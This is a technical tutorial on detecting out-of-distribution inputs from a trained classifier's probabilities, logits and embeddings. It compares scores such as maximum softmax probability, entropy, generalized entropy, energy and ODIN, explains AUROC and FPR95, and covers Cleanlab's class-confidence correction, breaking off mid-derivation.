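# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from a trained classifier's embeddings and predicted probabilities

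## What the detector is given and what it must decide

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a machine learning model was trained on. Classifiers need it because they assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes learned from labelled examples. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one, most often because it belongs to none of the known classes. For example, a diagnostic model that has learned ten diseases will assign one of the ten to a patient with an eleventh. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives such misdiagnosis as a reason for studying the problem.

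CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, six of animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) and four of vehicles. A classifier trained only on the animals will label a photograph of a truck as one of those six animals. Tkachenko and Mueller tested a detector on this case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Embeddings or Predictions*, and the test images it ranked as most atypical were all non-animals.

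### From image to probabilities

The truck passes through the network in stages. The input is a grid of pixel values, 32 by 32 in three colours. The network's layers turn it into an embedding, a list of numbers usually taken from the layer just before the class outputs. Its length depends on the network: 1,024 numbers for the Swin Transformer and 2,048 for the ResNet-50, the two image classifiers that Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Back to the Basics*, used. A last layer combines these into six logits, one raw number per animal, which may be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function then converts the logits into predicted probabilities, six positive numbers that sum to one:

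probability of a class = exp(logit of that class) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

Suppose the classifier gives the truck image a logit of 4 for horse, 1 for deer and 0 for each of the other four animals. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and four 1s, which add up to 61.3, so the predicted probability of horse is 54.6 / 61.3, or 89%. With a logit of 6 for horse, it would be 98%. The formula has no term for the possibility that the image shows none of the six animals.

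A classifier can assign a high probability to its prediction even when the input is unlike its training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed much of this problem to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small additions to a logit into large changes in probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the probability of the predicted digit averaged 91%. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) showed a CIFAR-10 classifier assigning a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number.

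The classifier loses information at each step from embedding to logits to probabilities. Six logits can hold far less information than 2,048 embedding values, and softmax then removes the overall level of the logits, since adding 5 to every logit leaves all six probabilities unchanged. A detector may use any of the embedding, logits and probabilities, and what it can detect depends on which it uses.

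### A score and a threshold

A post-hoc detector is added to a trained classifier without changing the classifier's weights. It consists of an OOD score, which is a function that turns one input's embedding, logits or probabilities into a single number, and a threshold on that number. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) flag an input as OOD if its score is at or above the threshold and otherwise treat it as ID. If the score is one minus the largest predicted probability, the truck above scores 0.11, so with a threshold of 0.3 the detector accepts it as a horse. Accepted inputs keep the classifier's usual answer, and the deployer decides what happens to flagged inputs, for instance whether a person reviews them.

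One reason to leave the classifier unchanged is that retraining can be prohibitively expensive in production, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Kuan and Mueller add that a team can tune a classifier against labels it already has, but in practice it rarely has labels showing which inputs are OOD, so a detector with many settings of its own is hard to tune. A detector that works on any trained classifier may also improve whenever someone trains a better one.

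There is a similar reason for wanting to do without OOD examples. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, point out that no training set can cover the endless variety of inputs a classifier was never meant to handle. Training on a few thousand truck images would help the animal classifier with trucks, but perhaps little with X-rays.

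Training on examples of outliers can make a detector more accurate. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned classifiers to assign equal probability to every class on a large collection of unrelated images, then tested them on OOD datasets absent from that collection. For CIFAR-10, the detector wrongly flagged 9.5% of ordinary images while catching 95% of the OOD ones, down from 34.9% without the fine-tuning. But Zhang and colleagues later found that outlier data helps mainly when the OOD inputs at test time resemble the outliers used in training.

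A post-hoc method can still use OOD data. Liang and colleagues left the network's weights unchanged, but they used 1,000 held-out images from each OOD test dataset to choose their method's two settings. Zhang and colleagues list this among the practices that make published results too optimistic. Someone who deploys the method without such images cannot expect to match the published results.

### Which differences should raise a flag

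Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways that inputs can come from a different distribution. Semantic shift is a change in which classes appear, as when the animal classifier is given a photograph of a truck. Covariate shift is a change in how the known classes look, as when the photographs are blurred or come from another camera. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent and as requiring separate detectors. In its driving example, one detector has to flag a bicycle as an unknown object, and another has to flag night-time scenes, where the system is likely to perform worse even though every object may be familiar.

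Most research on OOD detection concerns semantic shift. On that view, a blurred dog is still a dog, and the classifier should label it as one. Formal definitions don't fully settle which inputs count as OOD. Zhang and colleagues define a distribution as OOD, roughly, when nearly all of its examples fall where the training distribution has almost no probability. Images of cars clearly qualify if the classifier was trained only on animals. Taken literally, the definition also covers dogs blurred far more heavily than any in the training data, yet in the same paper they count blurred dogs as in-distribution because "dog" is one of the training labels.

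The deployer has to choose which shifts count as OOD, and the right choice depends on the application. Yang and colleagues count an input as OOD if the model cannot, or should not, generalise to it. A photo-sorting classifier should cope with blur, but in medical imaging it may be better to treat such changes as OOD. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists image quality, scanning protocol and patient group among the covariates that can shift, and Yang and colleagues say that high-risk medical models should answer only for inputs that match the training distribution exactly.

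The choice matters because, according to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), common detectors meant to find new classes rely heavily on covariate shift, so they tend to flag familiar classes in unfamiliar styles. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, by adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known categories to the ID side of the test. The AUROC of a detector based on the largest predicted probability (a measure explained below, where 50% is chance) fell from 76% to 61% on the harder OOD datasets. Some of those unwanted flags may still be useful, because the classifier got many of the added images wrong. Its accuracy was 76% on ordinary images and only 54% once the added images were included.

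Benchmarks also sort OOD data by difficulty. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs hardly resemble it at all. Genç et al. (2026) still use this split in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), separated the two groups by type of shift. Near-OOD datasets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD datasets also look obviously different. By that rule, a CIFAR-10 truck is near-OOD for the animal classifier because it comes from the same collection as the animals, and a handwritten digit is far-OOD. For ImageNet-1K, with its 1,000 varied categories, Zhang and colleagues found no clear division of this kind, so they grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Detectors are therefore expected to do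 worse on ImageNet's near-OOD group because of how the groups were chosen.

### AUROC and FPR95

To test a detector, researchers score a set of ID inputs and a set of OOD inputs and measure how well the scores separate the two sets. They usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input ranks as more atypical than a randomly chosen ID input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

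Suppose three ID images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD images score 0.3 and 0.9, with higher scores meaning more atypical. There are six pairs of one OOD and one ID image. The OOD image at 0.9 scores higher than all three ID images, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Changing 0.9 to 900 would not affect the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

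AUROC needs no threshold, but this is also a weakness for deployers, because a running detector uses one. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures performance at a single threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. In the small example, three ID images cannot give exactly 95%, so we set the threshold just above 0.4 to let all three pass. The OOD image at 0.3 also passes and the one at 0.9 does not, so the rate is 50%.

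AUROC and FPR95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a rough scale, which they called debatable, on which an AUROC above 90% is excellent. Liu and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 classifier's largest predicted probability as the score and tested it on six OOD datasets. The AUROC averaged 90.9%, which is excellent on that scale, but the FPR95 averaged 51%, so about half of the OOD images passed as in-distribution.

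Neither figure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the threshold passes 95% of the rest, and FPR95 is 51%. The detector then flags 49 OOD inputs and 495 ordinary ones, so about one flag in eleven is correct.

Sources differ on two conventions that affect comparisons of published numbers, one of which is the direction of the score. Zhang and colleagues treat a high score as OOD. Liang and colleagues treat a low score as OOD, as do Liu and colleagues, who flip the sign of their score so that ID inputs score higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that AUROC stays the same if one reverses the scores and also swaps which group counts as positive. Reversing only the scores turns the 0.83 above into 0.17. An AUROC well below 0.5 is therefore a reason to look for a sign error, although some detectors do perform that badly on some data.

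Papers also differ on what "positive" means in FPR95. Liang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich and Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the small example, catching both OOD images requires a threshold of 0.3, which also flags the ID image at 0.4. FPR95 is then one in three, or 33%, compared with 50% under the ID-positive version for the same scores. The ID-positive version is more practical for a deployer, because finding a threshold that passes 95% of ID inputs requires only ID data, while finding one that catches 95% of OOD inputs requires a sample of OOD inputs. From here on, FPR95 means the ID-positive version.

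### Uncertainty about the label and uncertainty from lack of data

A low top probability can come from chance, which is called aleatoric uncertainty, or from lack of knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The uncertainty about whether a fair coin will land heads or tails is aleatoric, because studying the coin does not help anyone predict the result. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but this uncertainty is epistemic because they can look the word up.

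If a photograph is so blurred that it could show a cat or a dog, the animal classifier's uncertainty is aleatoric. A probability of one half for each is correct, and the image is still ID. The uncertainty about the truck is epistemic, because the training data contained nothing like it. An OOD detector should flag the truck but not the blurred photograph. Kuan and Mueller observe that an ordinary classifier's predicted probabilities are suited to detecting aleatoric uncertainty instead. They reflect how close an input is to the boundary between classes, and an input can be far from both every boundary and all the training data.

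Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, built a test that separates ambiguous inputs from OOD ones. They added deliberately ambiguous digits to MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. The entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, separated clear digits from ambiguous ones. It was erratic on clothing, where networks trained on the same data could give the same image a low value, a high one or anything between. The density of training embeddings around an input separated clothing from digits in a network trained with constraints on its embeddings, but clothing and digits overlapped in two older networks without those constraints. Density also failed to separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, so neither quantity can replace the other.

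The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the coin and dictionary examples suggest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms incoherently, applying "epistemic" to measures of density, information and variance that need not agree. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that more data can fail to remove epistemic uncertainty, even though the term is commonly defined as the part that more data removes. It constructs uncertainty that no amount of data from the deployment distribution reduces but that a single observation from another source eliminates. Similarly, a million more animal photographs would teach the classifier nothing about trucks. Only a modest part of the distinction is useful for OOD detection, namely that a good score should rise when the training data contains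 nothing similar to the input, whatever one calls that uncertainty.

### From the 2016 baseline to Cleanlab's reports

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Their paper, released as a preprint in 2016 and published at a conference in 2017, proposed using the classifier's largest predicted probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as a score. A low MSP suggests that the input is OOD. They also reused existing datasets as stand-ins for OOD inputs, which made detectors easy to compare. MSP reached an AUROC of 95% in separating CIFAR-10 photographs from photographs of scenes. For a grammatical tagger trained on newspaper text, it reached only 61% in separating that text from weblogs, which are close to it in style.

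An alternative is to model the training data directly and flag inputs to which the model assigns low probability, but this can fail. In 2018 Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich reported that advanced generative models trained on CIFAR-10 could assign higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Other work continued to use trained classifiers. In 2017 Liang and colleagues rescaled the logits and slightly altered each input before computing the softmax, which cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on one pair of datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues describe a 2018 method that uses the embeddings, fitting a Gaussian distribution to each class and measuring an input's distance from it. In 2020 Liu and colleagues computed a score from the logits without the softmax step, which reduced the 51% average above to 33%.

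By 2022 there were many methods, often complicated, and Cleanlab argued for simpler ones in two reports that year. In a workshop paper, Kuan and Mueller recommended scoring an input by the average distance from its embedding to its nearest training embeddings. An article titled "A Simple Adjustment Improves Out-of-Distribution Detection for Any Classifier" used only the predicted probabilities, corrected for the classifier's tendency to predict some classes more than others. Cleanlab added both methods to its open-source library.

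## Scoring an input from the predicted probabilities or logits

A classifier already produces logits and predicted probabilities for every input, so the detectors that need the least extra computation score the input from these numbers alone. Most of these detectors need no training data. They differ in how many of the numbers they use and in whether they use the logits or the softmax probabilities.

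### The largest probability

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). A low value suggests the input is OOD because training pushes a network to put almost all the probability on one class.

Hendrycks and Gimpel argued that OOD inputs tend to get a lower MSP than ID inputs, even when both values are high, though they did not trust the value itself as a measure of confidence. To test their claim, they trained ordinary classifiers on images, text and speech, then measured how well MSP separated each classifier's own test data from another dataset. The table below shows some of their results, with the average MSP of the OOD inputs in the last column.

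| Classifier trained on | OOD inputs | AUROC | Average MSP on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| Handwritten digits | Other handwritten characters | 96% | 86% |
| Handwritten digits | Typeface characters | 85% | 92% |
| Film reviews | Product and other customer reviews | 95% | 62% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| Newspaper text (word tagging) | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
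| English speech | Chinese speech | 85% | 64% |

The digit classifier gave typeface characters an average top probability of 92%, yet MSP ranked a random typeface character as more atypical than a random digit 85% of the time. MSP did worse on the held-out newsgroups, which come from the same collection as the training text.

MSP also separated correct from incorrect predictions on ID test images, with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. A low MSP may therefore mean that the input is unfamiliar, or that it is familiar but misclassified. The paper is inconsistent about whether the ID images in its OOD tests included misclassified ones. Excluding them would inflate the results, because they tend to have low MSP.

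### Entropy

MSP ignores how the classifier divides the rest of the probability. Entropy uses all of it:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K)

Here K is the number of classes and the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum of log K, or 2.30 for ten classes, when all classes are equally probable. High entropy suggests that the input is OOD.

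Suppose a ten-class classifier gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each for one image. For a second image, it gives one class 0.5 and splits the other half evenly among the remaining nine. MSP is 0.5 for both images, but the entropy is 0.69 for the first and 1.79 for the second. Kuan and Mueller use this comparison and reason that the first image is more likely to be a hard ID example that could fit either of two labels.

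Entropy's advantage over the maximum softmax probability (MSP) shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. The entropy of a ten-class prediction can range from 0.69 to 1.79 nats at an MSP of 0.5, but only from 0.056 to 0.078 at an MSP of 0.99, so the two scores rank confident predictions almost identically. With two classes, they always give the same ranking.

Experiments fit this pattern. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) found no significant gain from entropy on ordinary, overconfident networks, but a clear gain on networks trained to give less extreme probabilities. In *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), entropy beat MSP in every comparison on CIFAR-10 classifiers, but always by less than 0.6 AUROC points. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) compared the two across many networks, and the median network did better with entropy at 8 of the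 11 difficulty levels. Entropy takes negligible extra computation, so there is little reason to prefer MSP when all the probabilities are available.

### Generalized entropy

Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, proposed a generalized entropy that reacts more strongly to small departures from certainty:

GEN = sum of p^γ × (1 − p)^γ over the M largest probabilities

The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1, and they recommend 0.1. A high sum suggests that the input is OOD, although they put a minus sign in front so that ID inputs score higher. They assume that training drives predictions on familiar inputs towards 100% for one class. If so, even a small shortfall from 100% may be informative.

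A small γ magnifies that shortfall. If a two-class classifier predicts 0.99 and 0.01, entropy is 8% of its maximum, while GEN with γ = 0.1 is 72% of its maximum. In the ten-class example, GEN is 1.74 for the image split between two classes and 7.57 for the image with the even spread, a much wider gap than with entropy.

The same sensitivity causes trouble when there are many classes. At γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of one in a million adds 0.25 to the sum, while a class with a probability of one half adds only 0.87. Nine hundred classes at one in a million would add about 226, and if they all fell to one in ten million, they would add about 180. Meaningless variation among unlikely classes could therefore outweigh the contribution of the likely ones. To avoid this, GEN counts only the M largest probabilities, and the paper sets M to 100 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

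On ImageNet-1K, GEN's AUROC averaged 85.8% across four OOD datasets and four classifiers, compared with 82.6% for entropy and 81.2% for MSP. Liu, Lochman and Zach showed how performance varied with M and γ on the same OOD datasets, and acknowledged that evaluating directly on test data does not suit real applications. They therefore also tested GEN on two datasets they had not used before, where it still beat the other methods that need no training data, but by about one point. That smaller lead is probably a better estimate of the gain in deployment.

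### Maximum logit and energy

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) both become probabilities of 98.7%, 0.7% and 0.7%. MSP, entropy and GEN therefore give both inputs the same score. But the first input's logits are higher by 5 for every class, which may mean that it contains more of the features the network learned to detect.

Two scores keep this information. One is the maximum logit, here 10 and 5, and a low value suggests OOD. The other is the energy:

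energy = −log(exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(f_K))

where f₁ to f_K are the logits. The part after the minus sign, called log-sum-exp, is about 10.01 for the first input and 5.01 for the second. The energies are therefore −10.01 and −5.01, and the higher one suggests OOD. Both scores need the logits but no training data.

Liu and colleagues, who proposed the energy score in 2020, related it to MSP by showing that the logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus log-sum-exp. These two terms usually rise and fall together, so the subtraction cancels most of the information they share. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had log-sum-exp values of 11.19 and 7.11, but their top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99.

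Log-sum-exp is close to the maximum logit. It is never lower, and with K classes it is higher by at most log K, which is 2.30 for ten classes. The two differ most when many classes have similar logits, and are nearly equal when one logit is much larger than the rest.

Both can also help with familiar inputs that resemble two classes. Compare two inputs to a ten-class classifier:

- Input A has logits of 10 and 9 for two classes and 0 for the other eight.
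- Input B has a logit of 4 for one class and 0 for the other nine.

MSP is 0.73 for A and 0.86 for B, so it ranks A as more atypical. The maximum logit is 10 for A and 4 for B, so it ranks B as more atypical, as does energy. This second ranking is correct if A is a dog of a breed halfway between two known breeds and B is a truck that faintly resembles a horse. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the maximum logit clearly outperforms MSP in finding unknown objects in driving scenes, where the network labels every pixel.

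There is also a theoretical argument for energy. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) treats exp(−energy), divided by a constant, as the probability density of the input, so low energy would mean that the input is common in the training distribution. *Skeleton-OOD* (2024), on recognising human actions, adds that ordinary classifier training lowers the energy of ID inputs because it raises the logit of the correct class.

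The usual training loss doesn't force the log-sum-exp of the logits to match how common an input is, so interpreting it as a density is less justified than it seems. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so it would be the same if the network added 5 to all the logits of one input and nothing to those of another. Training does still tend to produce large logits for familiar inputs.

Results for energy are mixed. Mukhoti and colleagues compared it with entropy on a CIFAR-10 classifier and three OOD datasets, and the two were within about half a point of AUROC on each dataset. In tests by Liu, Lochman and Zach, energy scored 94.9% and MSP 89.3% on one ImageNet classifier, ViT, but on another, DeiT, energy scored 72.8% and MSP 79.4%. Both classifiers are vision transformers of the same size, so the overall level of the logits seems to be informative in some trained networks and misleading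 in others.

### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. A temperature of 10 changes the MSP of input A above from 0.73 to 0.21 and that of input B from 0.86 to 0.14, so B now ranks as more atypical than A. Temperature scaling can therefore change the AUROC of MSP when there are more than two classes, although Liu, Lochman and Zach suggest that it should not. With two classes, it does not affect the AUROC.

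At very high temperatures, ranking inputs by MSP becomes the same as ranking them by the maximum logit minus the average logit. This supports the explanation in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) that temperature scaling works by moving the softmax score back towards the logits. According to the paper, this finding led to the maximum logit score. However, temperature scaling only partly recovers the information in the logits, since (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) give identical probabilities at any temperature.

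A moderate temperature also prevents ties caused by rounding. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, MSP rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit leads the others by about 20, so a detector cannot rank inputs beyond that point. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, avoided these ties by multiplying the logits by 0.1 before computing entropy. On a classifier of diseased bean leaves, the scaling raised the AUROC from 98.2% to 99.0%.

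ODIN, the 2017 method of Liang and colleagues, combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input. It works in four steps:

1. Run the input through the network and compute MSP at temperature T.
2. Compute the gradient of its logarithm with respect to each pixel, which shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise MSP.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises MSP.
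4. Run the altered image through the network and use its MSP at temperature T as the score.

The method relies on the change raising MSP more for ID images than for OOD images. It needs access to the network's gradients and takes two forward passes and one backward pass per input. It also needs values for T and ε, which Liang and colleagues tuned on OOD images. In the four-classifier comparison by Liu, Lochman and Zach, ODIN averaged 81.2%, the same as plain MSP, so the extra work may not improve detection on a modern classifier.

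### Why uncertainty about the label can reveal OOD inputs

MSP and entropy measure uncertainty about the label, not whether the training data included similar inputs. *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection: Entropy Considered Harmful* (Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues, 2021) advises against using entropy to detect OOD inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) similarly argues that the objectives of detection methods don't match the task of detecting OOD inputs.

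Kirsch and colleagues have two objections. One is that ambiguous ID inputs also have high entropy, so the detector flags them as OOD. The problem is hard to see on standard benchmarks because their curators chose mostly clear images. Mukhoti and colleagues, from the same group, showed that it hurts active learning, where an algorithm repeatedly picks images for people to label. Their pool held 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. When the algorithm picked images by entropy, the classifier's accuracy peaked at about 50%. When it picked images whose embeddings were far from the training data, accuracy reached 70% after 240 labels.

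The other objection is that a single network's entropy is unreliable for OOD inputs in particular. Suppose two animal classifiers are trained on the same data. For an image of a truck, one gives horse a probability of 100% and the other gives deer 100%. For a blurred photograph, both give cat and dog 50% each. Averaging the two networks' probabilities gives both images an entropy of 0.69. But each network alone has an entropy of 0 for the truck and 0.69 for the blurred photograph, so a detector using either one would flag the photograph instead of the truck, which is the OOD input.

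Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general version. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the networks' average entropy plus a term for their disagreement. If this total is the same for two inputs but the networks disagree more about one of them, their average entropy must be lower for that input, so at least one network must give it lower entropy than the other input. The proof does not show how often this happens, or that any particular network will rank the two inputs in the wrong order.

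Pearce and colleagues counter that if label uncertainty held no information about unfamiliar inputs, its AUROC would be 50%, but it ranges from 75% to 99% across datasets and networks. They attribute this to how unfamiliar inputs change a deep network's embeddings. Each logit depends on the length of the embedding and on how closely its direction matches that of the class. The network has learned features that distinguish the known classes. An OOD image tends to contain fewer of these features, which makes its embedding shorter, or to combine them in unusual ways, which turns the embedding away from every class. In a normally trained network, both effects make the probabilities more even.

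In one experiment, a network trained on black-and-white digits of 9 by 9 pixels was given about 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the most confident predictions all had some features of the digits. In another experiment, the directions of the classes in the last layer were either fixed before training or learned with the rest of the network. Accuracy on digits was about 99.5% in every case, but the network was good at detecting pictures of clothing as out-of-distribution only when the directions were evenly spaced or learned.

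By a known theorem, multiplying an input by a large enough number can make many common networks arbitrarily confident. Pearce and colleagues doubt that this matters much for ordinary images, because pixels have a maximum brightness.

An older result supports their account. Hendrycks and Gimpel added background noise to recorded speech and tested two networks. The noise more than doubled the first network's errors, and MSP detected the noisy recordings with an AUROC of 98% to 100%. The second network's error rate rose only from 29.7% to 30.4%, and the AUROC ranged from 68% to 94%. MSP seems to detect unfamiliar inputs largely when they disrupt the classifier's predictions, and can miss those that don't.

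Pearce and colleagues measured how much worse a detector does when it uses only probabilities instead of embeddings. They trained networks on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD data. Entropy averaged an AUROC of 88.4%, and a score based on the density of training embeddings averaged 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to overconfident predictions and ambiguous training images. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect score to OOD images whose embeddings overlap with those of training images, which no score computed from the last layer could separate. This split is correct only if their density estimate was accurate. Otherwise, a better embedding score could recover some of the 7.4 points.

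The evidence refutes the claim that entropy carries no information about whether an input is OOD. It doesn't answer the objection about ambiguous inputs, because Pearce and colleagues deliberately used datasets with little ambiguity and OOD images unrelated to them. A deployer can check how serious the problem is by looking at the held-out ID examples with the highest entropy. If many of them are ordinary borderline cases, OOD inputs will be mixed in with them when inputs are ranked by entropy. This matters less if the aim is to send doubtful predictions to a person, who should probably see the borderline cases too, than if the aim is to discover new classes.

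### When only probabilities are available

Many deployers use a classifier through an API that returns predictions without giving access to the network. Liu, Lochman and Zach designed GEN for this case. The table lists what each score needs.

| Score | Formula | Suggests OOD | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | largest p | low | largest probability |
| Entropy | −Σ p log p | high | all probabilities |
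| GEN | Σ p^γ (1 − p)^γ over the top M | high | M largest probabilities |
| Maximum logit | largest f | low | logits |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(f) | high | logits |
| MSP with temperature | largest softmax(f / T) | low | logits or all probabilities; T |
| ODIN | the same, on an altered input | low | gradients; T and ε |

Temperature scaling is still possible when only the probabilities are available. The logarithm of each probability equals its logit minus log-sum-exp, so the logarithms are the original logits shifted by an unknown constant, and adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax. The maximum logit and energy do depend on that constant, so they can't be recovered from the probabilities. ODIN's change to the input is also impossible because it requires gradients.

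*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists other scores that need only probabilities, including collision entropy, −log Σ p², which gives more weight to the larger probabilities. For the two ten-class images with an MSP of 0.5, the collision entropies are 0.69 and 1.28.

A deployer who also has some ID examples can use KL matching. This method uses the ID examples to compute an average vector of predicted probabilities for each class, then scores a new input by how far its probabilities are from the nearest average. In the four-classifier comparison by Liu, Lochman and Zach, its average AUROC was 85.4%, close to GEN's 85.8%.

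The API's output format also affects which scores are usable. If the API returns only the top five classes, MSP is still exact and GEN works with M = 5, but computing entropy requires guessing how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. If it rounds probabilities to two decimal places, every prediction above 99.5% has the same MSP. If it returns only a label, none of these scores can be computed.

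### Cleanlab's options

The OutOfDistribution class in Cleanlab's open-source library accepts either embeddings or predicted probabilities. Cleanlab's *outlier* documentation lists three methods for probabilities. The default, "entropy", divides the entropy by log K and subtracts the result from 1. "Least confidence" is MSP, and "gen" is generalized entropy with M = 100 and γ = 0.1. All three give scores between 0 and 1, and low scores indicate OOD inputs. The two ten-class images score 0.70 and 0.22 with the entropy method, and 0.5 each with least confidence.

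The printed formula for the entropy method has a sign error that would give scores above 1, but the code computes the score correctly. By default, the library corrects the probabilities for uneven confidence across classes, which requires labelled examples. The library prints a warning against combining this correction with GEN.

Cleanlab's source code for the GEN option applies a softmax to whatever the user supplies, although the documentation asks for probabilities, which have already been through one. The second softmax flattens the probabilities so much that, with ten classes, a prediction of 100% becomes 23%. For the two images above, the GEN sums change from 1.74 and 7.57 to 7.84 and 7.85, so the difference between them almost disappears. To get the published formula, the user can supply logits, or the logarithms of the probabilities, and switch off the class correction. With fewer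 than 100 classes, the user should also lower M, as recommended in the library's warning.

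## Correcting the probabilities for uneven confidence across classes

MSP and entropy treat a top probability of 70% the same way for every class, but 70% may be unusually low for one class and normal for another. In *A Simple Adjustment Improves Out-of-Distribution Detection for Any Classifier* (October 2022), Tkachenko, Mueller and Northcutt give the example of an ImageNet classifier, which typically predicts bananas with probability close to 1 but predicts ten similar-looking lizard classes with low probability. A detector based on MSP may therefore flag an ordinary lizard while accepting a strange object that the classifier mistakes for a banana. Uneven class sizes can cause the same problem, because classifiers tend to be less confident about classes with few training examples.

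The correction measures how confident the classifier usually is about each class and subtracts that amount from the class's predicted probability. It requires predicted probabilities for a set of labelled in-distribution examples, and it adds almost no computation per new input.

### The calculation

The method has five steps:

1. For each class k, take the examples labelled k and average the probability that the classifier gives to k. This is the class confidence average, c_k.
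2. For a new input, subtract c_k from the predicted probability p_k of every class.
3. Add the largest of the averages, c_max, to every result, so that none is negative.
4. Divide the results by their sum, Z, so that they again sum to one.
5. Compute MSP or entropy from these adjusted probabilities.

As a formula:

adjusted p_k = (p_k − c_k + c_max) / Z

Suppose a classifier has three classes, banana, gecko and iguana, with average confidences of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.70. It gives one image probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and another image 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. Both images have an MSP of 0.70, but the correction gives them different scores.

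| | Banana-like image | Gecko-like image |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probabilities | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 |
| After subtracting the averages | −0.25, −0.40, −0.60 | −0.75, 0.10, −0.60 |
| After adding 0.95 | 0.70, 0.55, 0.35 | 0.20, 1.05, 0.35 |
| After dividing by Z = 1.60 | 0.44, 0.34, 0.22 | 0.13, 0.66, 0.22 |
| MSP before and after | 0.70, 0.44 | 0.70, 0.66 |
| Entropy before and after | 0.80, 1.06 | 0.80, 0.87 |

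The banana-like image now looks more atypical on both scores. The classifier usually gives bananas a probability of 95%, so 70% is low for a banana but above average for a gecko.

The averages come from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019), which uses them to find mislabelled examples. It counts an example as a likely member of a class if the example's probability for that class reaches the class's average. Tkachenko and colleagues cite this work as proof that the averages are a natural threshold for judging whether a probability is reliable. But *Confident Learning* addresses wrong labels among known classes, so it doesn't establish that subtracting the averages helps to detect examples from unknown classes.

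### How the correction changes the ranking

Z is the same for every input. It is the sum of p_k − c_k + c_max over all classes, and the probabilities sum to one, so

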